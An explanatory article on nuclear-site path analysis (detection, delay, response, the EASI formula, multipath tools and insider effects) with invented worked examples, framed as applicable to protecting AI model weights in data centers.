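# Nuclear path analysis with insider and cyber help, and its use for AI data centers

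## What does a nuclear site protect against, and with what?

Nuclear path analysis is a method for judging whether a nuclear site could stop an intruder in time. An analyst lists the routes from outside the fence to dangerous material or critical equipment. For each route, the analyst estimates how long each step would take and how likely the intruder is to set off an alarm, then compares the result with the time the guards need to arrive. Operators can use the method to design defenses, and regulators can use it to check them. In principle, it suits any building that holds something worth stealing, including a data center that stores model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model.

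The analysis examines the site's physical protection system, which consists of the sensors, barriers, procedures and guards that detect, delay and respond to an adversary. Much of the vocabulary comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that trains foreign specialists in the subject, and from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose member states jointly draft guidance on nuclear security. The guidance is not binding, but most member states have adopted it in some form.

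### Theft and sabotage

In *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018), the IAEA names two primary risks. Someone might steal nuclear material to build a nuclear explosive, or sabotage the material or the facility, causing a harmful release of radioactivity. A state may also want to guard against blackouts or damage to an operator's reputation, but the guidance does not cover those.

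Protection against theft depends mainly on how useful the material would be to a bomb maker. The strictest rules apply to Category I, which begins at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. Smaller amounts fall into Categories II and III, and fresh uranium fuel enriched to less than 10 percent never rises above Category III. A state may move highly radioactive spent fuel down a category, because anyone handling it unshielded would begin to suffer serious harm within an hour. The IAEA is uneasy about allowing the lower category, because some adversaries have since shown that they are willing to die and so may not be deterred by radiation.

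The measure for sabotage is how much radioactive material it could release. Direct sabotage uses an outside source of energy, such as explosives, to scatter the material. Indirect sabotage uses energy already in the material, for example by damaging a reactor's cooling so that the core's own heat does the harm. To find which equipment matters, analysts assume that the saboteur succeeds without interference from fences or guards, then work out the consequences. Each state sets its own thresholds for unacceptable and severe releases.

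Matter (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter from Sandia's training course, models theft as a two-way path, because a thief has to get in and out again, and sabotage as a one-way path, because a saboteur only has to get in. Guards can therefore defeat theft by containment, which means stopping the thief at the boundary with the material still on site. Containment doesn't work against sabotage, because catching the saboteur on the way out doesn't undo the damage to, for example, a cooling system. Guards instead need denial, which means keeping the adversary away from the target, or at least stopping the work there before it is complete.

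The US National Nuclear Security Administration's *Response Forces and Protective Strategy* (2025), a set of training slides, applies this to a hypothetical research reactor. The thieves succeed only when they carry 10 kilograms of uranium-235, in fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, across the boundary of the protected area. If containment fails, the guards switch to locating and recovering the material. The saboteurs succeed once they are in a target area, such as the reactor hall or the control room, with the equipment and time to finish, so responders can only limit the damage if denial fails.

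Category I material is a partial exception to this division. The IAEA suggests that guards deny thieves access to it and turn to containment only if the thieves reach it, presumably because the material would be out of the site's control if containment failed.

### Detection, delay and response

Detection occurs when, for example, a fence sensor registers movement and an operator looks at the camera picture and sees a person climbing. A locked steel door that holds the climber up for several minutes provides delay. An armed team provides the response by driving to the building and blocking the way to the target.

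The IAEA divides detection into four steps: a sensor activates, an alarm signal starts, the signal reaches the people on watch, and someone assesses what caused it. Detection is complete only after the last step. Assessment is necessary because outdoor sensors also react to wind, rain and wildlife, and guards cannot treat every alarm as an attack. If an operator mistakes an intruder for a deer, nobody responds, just as if the sensor had not activated. Assessment also takes time, during which the intruder keeps moving.

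The probability of detection (PD) is the chance that a protection element senses the adversary and that someone then assesses the alarm correctly. The IAEA multiplies these two chances in its 2021 handbook on physical protection. In an invented example, if a sensor registers 90 percent of intruders and the operator correctly assesses 80 percent of the resulting alarms, PD is 72 percent. A guard who reports something odd or a search at a gate can also serve as the sensor.

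Walls, locks, cages and distance delay an attacker, but the delay helps the guards only if it comes after detection. If a door takes ten minutes to break and the only sensor is behind it, the guards learn of the attack when the door is already open. A sensor in front of the door would give them those ten minutes to respond. The IAEA therefore advises designers to put barriers and sensors next to each other, so that the attacker meets the barrier immediately after setting off the alarm. A barrier outside the sensors may still discourage an attacker or keep a vehicle bomb at a distance.

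Response has two parts, interruption and neutralization, and a site needs both because responders can arrive in time and still lose the fight. Interruption is complete when enough trained and equipped responders have reached the right place in time to stop the adversaries from finishing. Neutralization follows when the responders gain control of the adversaries or make them give up.

A site can trade these functions against one another. For example, the IAEA allows a short delay if the response is fast enough. Deterrence also matters, since good lighting and visible patrols may persuade people not to try, but nobody has a good way to measure it. The IAEA warns operators not to treat the absence of attacks as proof of deterrence.

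### The layout of a site

Most sites nest their defenses. Going inward, a person would normally cross these areas, each with its own layer of protection:

- The limited access area covers the facility as a whole. Category III material may stay here.
- The protected area lies inside it, behind a physical barrier, usually with sensors and cameras along the perimeter. Category II material belongs here.
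- Inner areas and vital areas lie inside the protected area. An inner area holds Category I material, which the operator keeps in a hardened room or enclosure. A vital area holds equipment or material whose sabotage could cause a severe release. One room can be both.

Fewer people have permission to enter each successive layer. An adversary should have to defeat several different measures in a row, and no side of the site should be much easier to get through than the others.

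Alarms and camera pictures go to the central alarm station, a permanently staffed room that is normally inside the protected area. Its operators assess alarms, send the guards and stay in contact with them. Even when the sensors and guards work, the site's protection can fail if information from the sensors doesn't reach the guards. The IAEA recommends hardening the room, restricting entry to it, giving it an uninterruptible power supply and protecting the alarm equipment against tampering and false signals. Messages should have more than one physical route. For the most dangerous targets, a backup station elsewhere on the site can take over if the main one fails or is attacked.

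Guards and response forces may be different people. Guards check passes, escort visitors, patrol and watch the alarms, and in some countries they are unarmed. The response force is armed, and its job is to interrupt and neutralize an attack. It may belong to the operator or the state, depending largely on national law on the use of force. The National Nuclear Security Administration prefers a dedicated force on or near the site in many situations, because attacks can be short and adversaries may be able to delay outside help. Where there is such a force, local police mostly seal off the surrounding area. National tactical teams bring special skills but are likely to take a long time to arrive.

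### The design basis threat

No site can defend itself against everyone, so the state decides which attackers the site must be able to defeat and describes them officially in a design basis threat. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) explains how to write one. Intelligence services, police, the armed forces and the nuclear regulator first pool what they know about possible attackers. They drop those who lack the ability to cause serious harm and may, with more caution, drop those who show neither motive nor intention. They may not drop an attacker on the grounds that existing fences would stop the attack, because the operator could later remove those fences if no threat on the list seemed to require them. Operators can comment, but the authority the state has put in charge makes the final decision.

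The IAEA provides a blank model. It has one column for armed adversaries and one for unarmed, and the state fills in such things as:

- whether they aim at theft or sabotage, and how many they are;
- their weapons, explosives, tools and vehicles or routes;
- whether they use stealth or force, and whether they are willing to kill or to die;
- what kind of help they have from insiders;
- their software, computer skills, persistence and ability to tamper with suppliers.

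The combination has to be believable. Adding together the worst features of every known group would describe an attacker who does not exist.

The authorities may also adjust the adversary's assumed capabilities for policy reasons, raising them to allow for poor intelligence or future change, or lowering them because protection costs money. The state also sets a threat level above which it takes over the main responsibility for protection from the operator. A site that meets its design basis threat has therefore shown that it can defeat the assumed adversary, but a stronger one may still get through.

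States protect the finished document as sensitive information. Anyone who read the real numbers would know what force the site is built to defeat and could plan to bring more. Published studies therefore use invented facilities and adversaries.

### Outsiders, insiders and cyber attackers

The capabilities in a design basis threat come from three sources, which an adversary can combine. Armed outsiders are the simplest to analyze. They start outside the fence and have to cross every layer by force, stealth or deceit.

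An insider is a person with authorized access, authority or knowledge who commits or helps with a malicious act. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) treats each of the three attributes as a separate advantage. Access lets a person pass barriers that would delay an outsider. Authority lets a person change what others do. A guard supervisor might tell a guard to skip the search of a vehicle, removing a chance of detection. Knowledge of the site helps a person choose the weakest target and the best moment. One attribute can be enough, so a manager at headquarters who rarely visits the plant may still be dangerous. Contractors, inspectors and emergency crews may be dangerous too.

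Insiders also differ in how far they will go:

- A passive insider supplies information and does nothing else.
- An active, nonviolent insider takes part, for instance by ignoring an alarm or opening a door, but would probably stop if identification became likely.
- An active, violent insider will also use force against colleagues.

The IAEA separately describes the unwitting insider, who means no harm but is exploited by an adversary, perhaps through a deceptive email. Insiders who act deliberately may be motivated by money, ideology, revenge, ego or coercion, and a person can acquire such a motive after years of good service. Matter counts an insider as part of every design basis threat. Insiders are hard to handle in path analysis because they can spread their actions over time. In an abrupt theft, the insider takes the wanted amount in a single event, and an analyst can draw a timeline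 for it much as for an outsider. In a protracted theft, the insider takes small amounts in many events, which may be spread over several days or weeks.

The third source is the cyber attacker. The IAEA considers a cyber attack alone very unlikely to be enough to steal nuclear material, because someone still has to carry the material away. The danger is a blended attack, in which a cyber attack supports a physical one by outsiders or insiders. Alarms, cameras, electronic locks and guard communications all depend on computers, and the IAEA and national regulators have separate rules for computer security. An alarm that never reaches the operator lowers the chance of detection, a lock that accepts a false credential removes delay, and a broken link to the guards lengthens the response. False data can be worse than a failure, because a blank screen at least alerts the operator to a problem. Sabotage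 can also involve the computers that run safety systems, so the IAEA's judgment about theft does not apply to it.

### Measuring the protection

PD describes a single protection element. Three other probabilities describe how the whole system would perform against a given adversary path, which is the ordered series of tasks that takes an adversary from outside the site to completed theft or sabotage.

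The probability of interruption (PI) is the chance that guards arrive before the adversary finishes. Analysts calculate it from the chances of detecting the adversary while guards still have time to respond. The probability of neutralization (PN) is the chance that guards who arrive in time defeat the adversary. System effectiveness (PE) is the chance that the protection system defeats the attack, and analysts usually calculate it as PI times PN.

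Because PE is PI multiplied by PN, a site can score well on both and still fall short of a required PE. *Physical Security Modeling* (Osborn, 2020) gives 85 percent as an example of the minimum PE that a regulator might set. A site with a PI of 90 percent and a PN of 90 percent has a PE of only 81 percent. Raising both to about 92 percent would bring PE to about 85 percent.

All of these figures assume that someone attacks. The IAEA considers the likelihood of an attempt very difficult to quantify and suggests that planners may treat it as certain. A PE of 85 percent therefore means that the site would defeat 85 in 100 attacks by the adversary in its design basis threat. The figure is also normally for the worst path. Matter rates a site by the lowest PE on any path to the target, so strengthening the main gate doesn't improve the rating if a side door is the easiest way in.

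## How do analysts calculate whether guards will arrive in time?

The probability of interruption (PI) depends on how long the adversary still needs when a sensor activates and how long the guards need to respond. Analysts compare these two times along one adversary path, then repeat this for the other paths to look for the lowest PI.

The classic formula for a single path is the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI). Sandia was building computer models of nuclear security by 1974, mostly with money from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Safeguards Methodology Development History* (Chapman, Bennett and colleagues, 1979) recounts that the first models simulated one attack many times over with random variations. This took so much computer time that nobody could cover all the ways of attacking a site. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) offered a much shorter calculation, which ran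 on a hand-held programmable calculator.

Other sites soon adopted EASI. *Research Information Letter No. 23* (Levine, 1978), an NRC memo, lists EASI's users as including Argonne, Oak Ridge and Savannah River, three US government nuclear sites, along with several engineering firms and power utilities. Sandia was still teaching EASI in 2011, by then as a spreadsheet.

### Timely detection

Detection is timely if the adversary still needs more time to finish than the guards need to respond. The response time starts when the sensor activates, so it includes assessing the alarm and telling the guards, as well as the time they take to equip themselves and get into position.

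Sites can measure these times in drills. A report by Sandia and the NRC, *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025), suggests using the 75th percentile, a time that about three quarters of the drills meet or beat. In the report's made-up data, assessing a perimeter alarm and passing it on takes 53 seconds, and a patrol then needs 140 seconds to be ready to confront the adversary, for a total response time of 193 seconds.

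At a hypothetical site, the response time is 200 seconds. A saboteur has to cross a fence and some open ground, get through two doors and then work at the target. Each sensor may detect the saboteur at the start of a task.

| Task | PD at the start | Time for the task | Time still needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 10 s | 490 s |
| Open ground | 0 | 30 s | 480 s |
| Building door | 0.8 | 90 s | 450 s |
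| Inner door | 0.9 | 240 s | 360 s |
| Work at target | 0 | 120 s | 120 s |

The last column comes from adding up the task times from the bottom. When the saboteur starts on the inner door, 360 seconds of work remain and the guards need only 200, so an alarm there is timely. When work at the target starts, only 120 seconds remain, so an alarm would be too late. The inner door is therefore the critical detection point, the last point on the path where detection is still timely.

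The simplest way to calculate PI is to count only the sensors up to and including the critical detection point. The guards arrive too late only if all of these sensors miss the adversary. If there are k of them, and they work independently of one another, then:

PI = 1 − (1 − PD₁) × (1 − PD₂) × … × (1 − PDₖ)

Each bracketed term is the chance that one sensor misses a saboteur. On the notional path, the fence sensor misses 50 percent of saboteurs, the building door sensor misses 20 percent and the inner door sensor misses 10 percent. The chance that all three miss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, so PI is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

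The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies for Regulated Facilities* (2019) works through a similar example, in which a theft takes three minutes and guards take 90 seconds to respond. Four sensors along the path have PDs of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The first three are timely and together give a PI of about 0.97. The fourth doesn't count because by then the thief needs less than 90 seconds to finish and leave.

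This formula treats the guards' arrival in time as either certain or impossible, although real guards and intruders vary in how long they take. In the IAEA's example, the thief still needs 108 seconds after reaching the third sensor, which leaves the guards 18 seconds to spare, so the formula treats their arrival in time as certain. If they were 19 seconds slower, it would give the third sensor no credit.

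### The EASI formula

EASI allows for this by treating every time as uncertain. The analyst enters a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how widely a time varies around its mean, for each of the adversary's tasks and for the response. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, give the mathematics in full. In slightly modernized notation, it is:

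PI = Σ Fᵢ × Φ(mᵢ / sᵢ)

Fᵢ = (1 − PA₁) × (1 − PA₂) × … × (1 − PAᵢ₋₁) × PAᵢ

PAᵢ = PDᵢ × PC

The symbols have the following meanings:

- i numbers the sensors in the order in which the adversary meets them, and Σ means that the analyst adds up the results for all of them.
- PDᵢ is the probability of detection at sensor i.
- PC is the probability of communication, the chance that news of the detection reaches the response force.
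- PAᵢ is the probability of an alarm in EASI's sense: sensor i detects the adversary and the response force hears about it.
- Fᵢ is the chance that sensor i produces the first alarm, which requires all the earlier ones to have failed. For the first sensor, it is simply PA₁.
- mᵢ is the mean spare time, meaning the mean time the adversary still needs at sensor i minus the mean response time.
- sᵢ is the standard deviation of the spare time. To find it, the analyst squares the standard deviations of all the remaining tasks and of the response time, adds the squares and takes the square root.
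- Φ converts the ratio of mᵢ to sᵢ into a probability, using the bell curve of the normal distribution. It gives the chance that the guards arrive before the adversary finishes, if the first alarm comes from sensor i.

If the guards and the adversary would finish at the same moment on average, the mean spare time is zero and Φ is 0.5. Φ is about 0.84 when the mean spare time is one standard deviation, and about 0.98 when it is two. The formula counts only the first alarm in an attack because the guards respond once, and including later alarms would count the same attack in PI more than once.

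To apply EASI to the notional path, suppose that each standard deviation is 30 percent of its mean, roughly the proportion in Sandia's training material, and that every detection reaches the guards, so PC is 1. At the inner door, the adversary still has to get through the door, which has a standard deviation of 72 seconds, and finish the work at the target, which has one of 36 seconds. The guards' response time has a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The standard deviation of the spare time is √(72² + 36² + 60²) = √10,080, or about 100 seconds. The mean spare time is 360 − 200 = 160 seconds, or 1.59 standard deviations, so the probability that guards alerted at the inner door arrive in time is Φ(1.59), or about 0.944.

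The same steps for the other two sensors complete the calculation:

| First alarm at | Chance of this (F) | Mean spare time (m) | Standard deviation (s) | Chance guards are in time (Φ) | Contribution to PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 290 s | 104 s | 0.997 | 0.499 |
| Building door | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 250 s | 104 s | 0.992 | 0.397 |
| Inner door | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 160 s | 100 s | 0.944 | 0.085 |

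The contributions add up to about 0.98, only slightly below the 0.99 from the simple formula, because on this path the guards usually have minutes to spare. (Bennett and Sasser's calculators had to approximate Φ with a simpler curve, which would give 0.97.)

The gap widens when time is short. If the guards needed 400 seconds instead of 200, detection at the fence or the building door would still be timely on average, and the simple formula would give 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90. But the mean spare time would be only 90 seconds at the fence and 50 at the building door, with standard deviations of almost 150 seconds. EASI gives a PI of 0.65, which means that more than one attack in three gets through, rather than the one in ten implied by the simple formula.

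Communication also affects PI. Bennett and Sasser use a PC of 0.9 in their examples, which would lower PI on the original notional path from 0.98 to 0.96. The loss is small because the formula assumes that each sensor's message has an independent chance of getting through. If the 10% failure rate instead came from a dead radio that blocked every message, the guards would miss one attack in ten regardless of how many sensors activated, and PI would be 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88.

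EASI also assumes that task times vary independently. Users supply all its inputs, and Bennett warned at the outset that the method is only as useful as the attack sequences and data they enter. EASI produces a single PI with no margin of error. *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach* tries to address this by drawing the inputs at random. Analysts can represent an insider or a cyber attack in the same inputs by lowering a PD, shortening a task time or lengthening the response time.

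### Where a sensor or a barrier helps

Analysts can use the formula to compare improvements before anyone pays for them. In one of Bennett and Sasser's examples, a saboteur crosses a fence and a yard, then goes through two locked doors to reach a vital component. The camera covering the yard has a PD of 0.3, and the sensors on the two doors each have a PD of 0.97. The guards need four minutes to respond.

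PI is only 0.35 because the good sensors are at the doors, too near the end of the saboteur's path. This is so even though, on paper, it is almost impossible to get past both doors unnoticed. The saboteur still needs 7.6 minutes when the camera could first detect them, but has only 3.6 minutes left after opening the first door and six seconds left after opening the second. The guards have a small chance of arriving in time if the alarm comes at the first door, and about one chance in a billion billion if it comes at the second.

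Bennett and Sasser then change one number at a time. Raising the camera's PD from 0.3 to 0.8 lifts PI from 0.35 to 0.75. Cutting the response time to two minutes instead raises PI to 0.91, because the sensor on the first door becomes timely. Improving the sensor on the second door would not raise PI.

They also analyze a theft on the same site plan, again with a mean response time of four minutes, and find a PI of 0.91. The thief has to break into a room, collect the material and carry it out past the fence. When the sensor on the outer door activates, the thief still needs more than nine minutes.

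Delay has to come after detection to be of use. On the notional path with the slow, 400-second response, suppose that the operator can afford a barrier that takes two minutes to get through. It could go outside the fence, where there are no sensors, or around the target:

| Notional path | PI, simple formula | PI, EASI |
|---|---|---|
| Response time of 200 s | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Response time of 400 s | 0.90 | 0.65 |
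| 400 s, with 120 s more delay outside the fence | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 400 s, with 120 s more delay at the target | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The outer barrier gives the guards no extra time to respond. Placed at the target, the same barrier adds two minutes to the spare time at every sensor on the path, so an alarm at the inner door again gives the guards enough time to arrive.

At some point, improvements also stop raising PI noticeably. *Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia training exercise, takes students through a sabotage path of eight tasks at an invented reactor. With a response time of 146 seconds, PI is 0.54. Cutting the response time to 90 seconds raises it to 0.88, and adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 0.99. The students then add a vibration sensor to an inner fence, early on the path, and PI stays at 0.99 to two decimal places. During the exercise, the critical detection point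 moves along the path from the run to the reactor building, to the building's vehicle doors, and finally to a door further in. A faster response can therefore make an existing sensor useful even if it previously detected intruders too late.

The point at which a sensor activates can also change the result. Bennett and Sasser place every sensor at the start of a task, and tell users to assign a sensor that activates when a door opens to the next task. The Sandia exercise and the IAEA's example instead place detection at the end of each task. On the notional path with a 200-second response, a vibration sensor on the inner door might activate when the saboteur starts to attack the door, with 360 seconds left. A switch that senses only the door opening would activate with 120 seconds left, which is too late. If all three sensors worked only at the end of their tasks, PI would fall from 0.99 to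 0.90 by the simple formula, and from 0.98 to 0.89 by EASI. Analysts therefore need to know what each sensor responds to, as well as how reliable it is.

### From one path to all of them

EASI evaluates only the path the analyst enters, but an adversary may choose another. To find the alternatives, analysts draw an adversary sequence diagram, a layer-by-layer map of a site that shows all adversary paths to a target. Areas such as the site grounds and the building interior appear as horizontal bands. Between neighboring bands, the diagram lists every way through, such as gates, doors, walls and roofs. A path uses one of these at each layer to reach the target and, for theft, to get back out.

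The number of paths grows quickly because the choices multiply. The IAEA's sample diagram has five layers, and multiplying the number of ways through each gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 144 paths. The IAEA plots PI for three of these and finds one at 0.4, far below the other two. If no other path is lower, the target's PI is 0.4.

Weak points in different layers can also combine. Suppose that the notional site has two more doors. A loading door into the building has a PD of 0.4 and takes 60 seconds to get through, and a second inner door has the same PD as the first, 0.9, but also takes only 60 seconds. There are now four paths. With a 200-second response, the simple formula gives:

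| Way into the building | Way into the inner room | Critical detection point | PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building door | First inner door | First inner door | 0.99 |
| Loading door | First inner door | First inner door | 0.97 |
| Building door | Second inner door | Building door | 0.90 |
| Loading door | Second inner door | Loading door | 0.70 |

Taken alone, the loading door lowers the chance that guards arrive in time by two percentage points, and the second inner door lowers it by nine. Together they lower it by 29. The quick inner door leaves the saboteur with only 180 seconds of work, so an alarm from its excellent sensor comes too late for guards to respond. The site then depends on the poor sensor at the loading door. Somebody who inspected the doors one by one could easily miss this combined effect.

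Multipath tools search the whole diagram for such combinations. They model an adversary who chooses the ways through with the lowest PD up to the critical detection point and the fastest ways after it, when an alarm would come too late for guards to arrive in time. On a small diagram, an analyst can find this path by hand, working outward from the target. The analyst adds up the shortest delays until the total exceeds the response time, which gives the critical detection point, then picks the lowest PDs from there to the edge of the site.

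On larger diagrams, software can often use the same shortest-path algorithms as route planners. The chances of slipping past successive sensors multiply, but their logarithms add, so the software can treat them like distances on a road. The IAEA cautions that these algorithms generally need fixed times and probabilities. If the times are uncertain, as in EASI, the software may have to check every path or use a search that will probably find the worst path.

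Several such tools exist. *Summary of Analysis Methodology Results of the Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies* (Snell, Rivers and Shull, 2017) describes SAVI and ProEv. SAVI, which the US Department of Energy commissioned, works from adversary sequence diagrams, while ProEv, a Czech program, works from a two-dimensional plan of the site. Snell, Rivers and Shull estimate that a security professional with no modeling experience can learn this kind of tool in a week. ASSESS, which the Department of Energy's laboratories released in 1989, listed the ten paths with the lowest probability of interruption (PI) for several types of adversary.

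The calculated PI should usually be lower than the true PI. For each door or wall, the analyst enters the lowest PD and the shortest delay that any method of attack could achieve, even if they come from different methods. A real adversary would then have to choose between the quietest method and the fastest. A high PI from a multipath tool is therefore reassuring if the inputs are sound, while a low one calls for a closer look.

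However, this caution doesn't cover paths missing from the model. Byrum and colleagues point out that no tool can find a route through an underground passage if nobody gave the analysts the drawings. They ask modelers to include ladders, hatches, climbable pipes and tunnels large enough for a person, as well as rooms normally too radioactive to enter.

### Neutralization and scenario analysis

PI is only the probability that guards arrive in time. To calculate system effectiveness (PE), analysts also need the probability of neutralization (PN), and to judge a complicated attack they need to analyze more than a single sequence of tasks. An IAEA research project, Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies (NUSAM), tried to combine these analyses from 2013 to 2017. Its participants tested the resulting procedure on an invented nuclear power plant, an irradiation facility and a shipment of radioactive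 material.

NUSAM has three steps. Analysts first assemble a data library of detection probabilities and delay times, then use path analysis to find the weakest paths, and finally build and test detailed scenarios. A path might include "penetrate fence", for example, while a scenario specifies how many people do it, what equipment they use, what time of day it is, and what their accomplices are doing meanwhile.

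Those accomplices can defeat the path calculation. The IAEA gives the example of an attack on a guard post at the same moment as the intrusion. Everyone hears it, so the chance of detection rises to nearly 1. But if the attack disables the nearest guards and the others are too far away to arrive in time, PI is zero. A path analysis that used the normal response time would give this attack a very high PI.

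Analysts can't test every scenario, so they have to choose. In one hypothetical NUSAM plan, five combinations of adversary and aim, three targets and three operating states of the plant give 45 possible scenarios. The planners exclude those that are physically impossible or ruled out by procedures, then select the ten that would challenge the site most. The weakest path is a natural starting point for designing a scenario, but not always the best one. Once a site has repaired its weakest path, the IAEA suggests looking at what path analysis leaves out, such as attacks on the guards or attacks by several teams.

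The analysts can then play the scenario out in several ways. In a tabletop exercise, people move the two sides around a map and discuss each decision. In a computer simulation, the software or human operators control the attackers and guards. In a force-on-force exercise, real guards face a mock adversary at the actual site. Path analysis takes far less work than the more elaborate simulations and can reveal an unacceptable PI before anyone builds one. At the irradiation facility, the NUSAM team ran a computer simulation and afterwards decided that cheaper methods would have been adequate.

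Methods for estimating PN have changed more than those for PI. In the late 1970s, Sandia paired EASI with the Brief Adversary Threat Loss Estimator, which calculated the likely winner of a gunfight from factors such as each side's numbers, weapons and cover, and the arrival of reinforcements. According to Byrum and colleagues, users at the Department of Energy eventually found it too simple to represent real battles. From about 1992 they turned to military simulations in which people controlled the fighters, so a ten-minute battle took at least ten minutes to run. This became impractical after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because the adversaries in the official threat descriptions changed so much. Newer programs run both sides without human players and can repeat an attack hundreds of times.

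Even with good estimates of both, multiplying PI by PN hides a difficulty, because the two are not independent. Guards who get an early alarm have time to gather and take up good positions, while those who get a late one may arrive a few at a time. Snell and colleagues therefore give a more exact formula, which calculates the outcome separately for each sensor that might give the first alarm:

PE = Σ Fᵢ × PIᵢ × PNᵢ

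Fᵢ is again the chance that the first alarm comes from sensor i. PIᵢ is the chance that guards responding to that alarm arrive in time, and PNᵢ is the chance that they then win.

On the original notional path, suppose PN is 0.9 after an alarm at the fence, 0.8 at the building door and 0.5 at the inner door. The exact formula gives a PE of 0.81. For the simple product, the IAEA advises using the PN at the critical detection point. That PN is 0.5 here, so the result is 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. The simple product is far too pessimistic in this case because the first alarm comes from the inner door in only 9 percent of attacks.

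When guards arrive in groups, analysts must also choose which group's arrival to use as the response time. With three groups, using the first arrival gives the highest probability of interrupting the attackers (PI), but perhaps a low probability of defeating them (PN). Waiting for the third group lowers PI but may raise PN. The IAEA suggests calculating PI times PN for each arrival time and reporting the response time that gives the highest product.

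PN also depends on how analysts estimate it. NUSAM's participants documented two ways of running a tabletop exercise, one from Oak Ridge and one from Sandia, and found they could give very different values of PN for the same scenario.

Byrum and colleagues now recommend that commercial nuclear sites avoid the multiplication. They would put the detection probabilities directly into a combat simulation, so that in some runs a sensor detects the adversary at the fence and in others the adversary gets much further before being detected. PE is then the share of runs that the defenders win. They would still use path analysis to find routes to simulate, especially at new sites and plants still being designed.

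## How does an insider's help change the calculation?

An insider's help changes the inputs to the calculation but not the formulas, so the analyst recalculates the critical detection point and the probability of interruption (PI) with the new values. This works best when the insider is helping outsiders, who still have to cross the site while the guards are on their way. Some analysts think PI is the wrong measure for an insider who works alone and can wait for a quiet time to act.

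A passive insider, who only supplies information, usually doesn't change a site's rating. The rating comes from the worst path, so the analyst already assumes the adversary knows where that path is. An active insider can make that path worse or turn a well-protected path into the worst one.

### Detection, delay and response

On the notional path from the previous section, a saboteur crosses a fence and open ground, gets through a building door and an inner door, and then needs two minutes at the target. If guards respond in 200 seconds, PI is 0.99 by the simple formula and 0.98 by EASI. An insider could help the saboteur by weakening detection, delay or response.

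Suppose first that an alarm operator dismisses the inner door's alarm as a fault, which lowers that door's probability of detection (PD) to zero. The saboteur still needs 360 seconds from there, but no one alerts the guards. The critical detection point moves back to the building door, the last place where an alarm can still reach the guards in time.

Suppose instead that someone with a key leaves the inner door unlocked, which cuts its delay from 240 seconds to zero. The sensor still works, but when it activates, the saboteur needs only the 120 seconds of work at the target to finish. Detection at that point is too late, so the building door again becomes the critical detection point.

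An insider can also slow the guards down or send them to the wrong place, for example by reporting a false emergency. The IAEA advises sites to write their response procedures assuming that someone involved in the response could be an adversary. If the insider doubles the response time to 400 seconds, an alarm at the inner door comes 40 seconds too late, and the critical detection point moves to the building door again.

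| Insider's help on the notional path | Critical detection point | PI, simple formula | PI, EASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inner door | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Inner door's alarm ignored | Building door | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Inner door unlocked | Building door | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Response time doubled | Building door | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The simple formula gives 0.90 in all three cases because it counts only the sensors at the fence and the building door, which together miss one saboteur in ten. EASI also accounts for how much time the guards have to spare. When the operator ignores the inner door's alarm, guards alerted at the building door still have 250 seconds to spare. When the inner door is unlocked, they have only 10 seconds, because the saboteur needs 210 seconds and the guards need 200.

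With the same 30 percent spread in every time as before, the EASI calculation for the unlocked door is:

| First alarm at | Chance of this (F) | Mean spare time (m) | Standard deviation (s) | Chance guards are in time (Φ) | Contribution to PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 50 s | 76 s | 0.746 | 0.373 |
| Building door | 0.4 | 10 s | 75 s | 0.553 | 0.221 |
| Inner door | 0.09 | −80 s | 70 s | 0.127 | 0.011 |

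Guards alerted at the building door have a margin of 10 seconds, but that spare time typically varies by 75 seconds. They therefore arrive in time only slightly more often than not, although the simple formula treats their timely arrival as certain.

Two kinds of insider help together lower the PI much more than either does alone. If an insider unlocks the inner door and also doubles the response time, no sensor on the path gives a timely alarm. The simple formula gives a PI of zero, and EASI gives 0.09.

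### Two open locks at a research reactor

Hawila and Chirayath (2016), in *Nuclear Security Risk Analysis*, made this kind of calculation for a hypothetical research reactor. An outsider crosses the fence and goes through a loading door, a vehicle gate and an inner door to destroy a pump. The guards need 75 seconds to respond. PI is 0.97 when everything works, and falls to 0.68 when an insider deactivates the locks on the loading door and the vehicle gate.

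The paper attributes its results to both the simple formula and EASI, but the two give different values. With the locks open, the tasks in the paper's table total 99 seconds. Only the fence sensor, with a PD of 0.8, and a 0.02 chance of detection on the run to the loading door come early enough to count. The simple formula therefore gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.80. EASI gives the published 0.68 if detection comes halfway through each task, the response time has a standard deviation of 30 percent and every alarm reaches the guards. The published figure therefore very probably came from EASI. The 0.97 can't be checked in the same way because the table omits the delays of the working locks.

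Hawila and Chirayath also assume that the sensors on the two unlocked doors still work, with PDs of 0.8 and 0.96. An insider who can unlock a door might well be able to silence its alarm. With the other assumptions unchanged, silencing both alarms would lower PI only a little further, to 0.65, because alarms from those doors already come too late more than half the time.

### How much should the model let an insider change?

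Hawila and Chirayath chose the two locks themselves, but in other studies software makes the choice. *MAPPS* (Setiawan, Chirayath and Kitcher, 2019) presents a program that simulates attacks along many paths. In the program, an insider who intervenes at a door or gate removes all of the delay there. The thesis behind the program, *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach*, found the lowest PI in the simulations that included insiders.

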